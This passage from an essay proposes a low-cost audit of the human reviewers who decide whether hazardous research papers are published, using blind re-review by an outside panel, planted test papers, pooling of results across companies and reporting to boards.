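The obliging reviewer, who fears complaints from senior authors, is harder to correct. Expected blame for a wrongful release is only 2, because people discover two in 100. If an audit exposed every wrongful release, the expected blame would rise to 100, but the blocking threshold would still be 8.3 per cent, well above the fair 4.8. To reach the fair threshold, the organisation would also have to reduce the blame for refusals, for example by sending authors' complaints to an appeal panel instead of to the reviewer's manager.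 If this change cut the expected blame for a wrongful block from 9 to 1, the audit would need to expose only one wrongful release in five.

### A small audit from tested parts

An organisation that reviews 200 papers a year and refuses ten could run a useful audit with 30 extra readings, or 15 per cent more work. For each decision, the reviewer would record the reasons and estimate the chances of harm and of another group publishing the result within a year. A second panel that included outsiders would then read the ten refused papers and the ten approved papers with the highest estimated risk, mixed together and without being told the first decisions. During the year, the ordinary reviewers would also receive ten test papers planted among the real submissions, five hazardous and five harmless.

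The re-review would also serve as the first renewal. If the panel thought a refused paper could be published, a third reader would decide whether to release it. Someone would search once a year to see whether any of the material still blocked had since been published.

One year would provide too few cases to judge any reviewer. If the panel disagreed with four of ten refusals, the interval would run from about 12 to 74 per cent. After three years the audit would have covered 30 refusals, enough for an estimate like the 23 to 59 per cent above. But it would have used only 15 hazardous seeded cases, and a reviewer who caught all of them could still be missing 18 per cent of hazards.

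Several companies could get more precise estimates sooner by pooling their results. Four companies would reach 60 hazardous cases in three years. Catching all 60 would put an upper limit of about 5 per cent on their average miss rate, but not on each company's own rate. Rivals have joined a common exercise before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies. They could withdraw from the exercise or remove confidential material, but METR sent them the final draft for information, not for approval.

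The audit would still not measure how many hazardous papers reviewers approve overall. The ten riskiest approvals don't represent the other 180, and checking a random sample large enough to find one or two hazards among those would take more work than the rest of the audit. Managers should know this before they treat a clean result as proof of safety.

The results should go to the board or another body above the reviewers' managers. Without naming any paper, the organisation could publish the number of refusals for each reason, how many of them the panel would have reversed, and how many seeded cases reviewers got wrong. The outside panel members should be free to say so if the organisation changes or withholds any of these totals.

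Conferences have tested double review, airports have tested seeded cases and METR has checked the reasons for redactions, but nobody has reported combining the three methods for hazard review. An organisation that can't spare 30 readings could start with the form, which takes a few minutes per paper. Without the form, a later auditor would have to guess what the reviewer knew and why the paper wasn't published.
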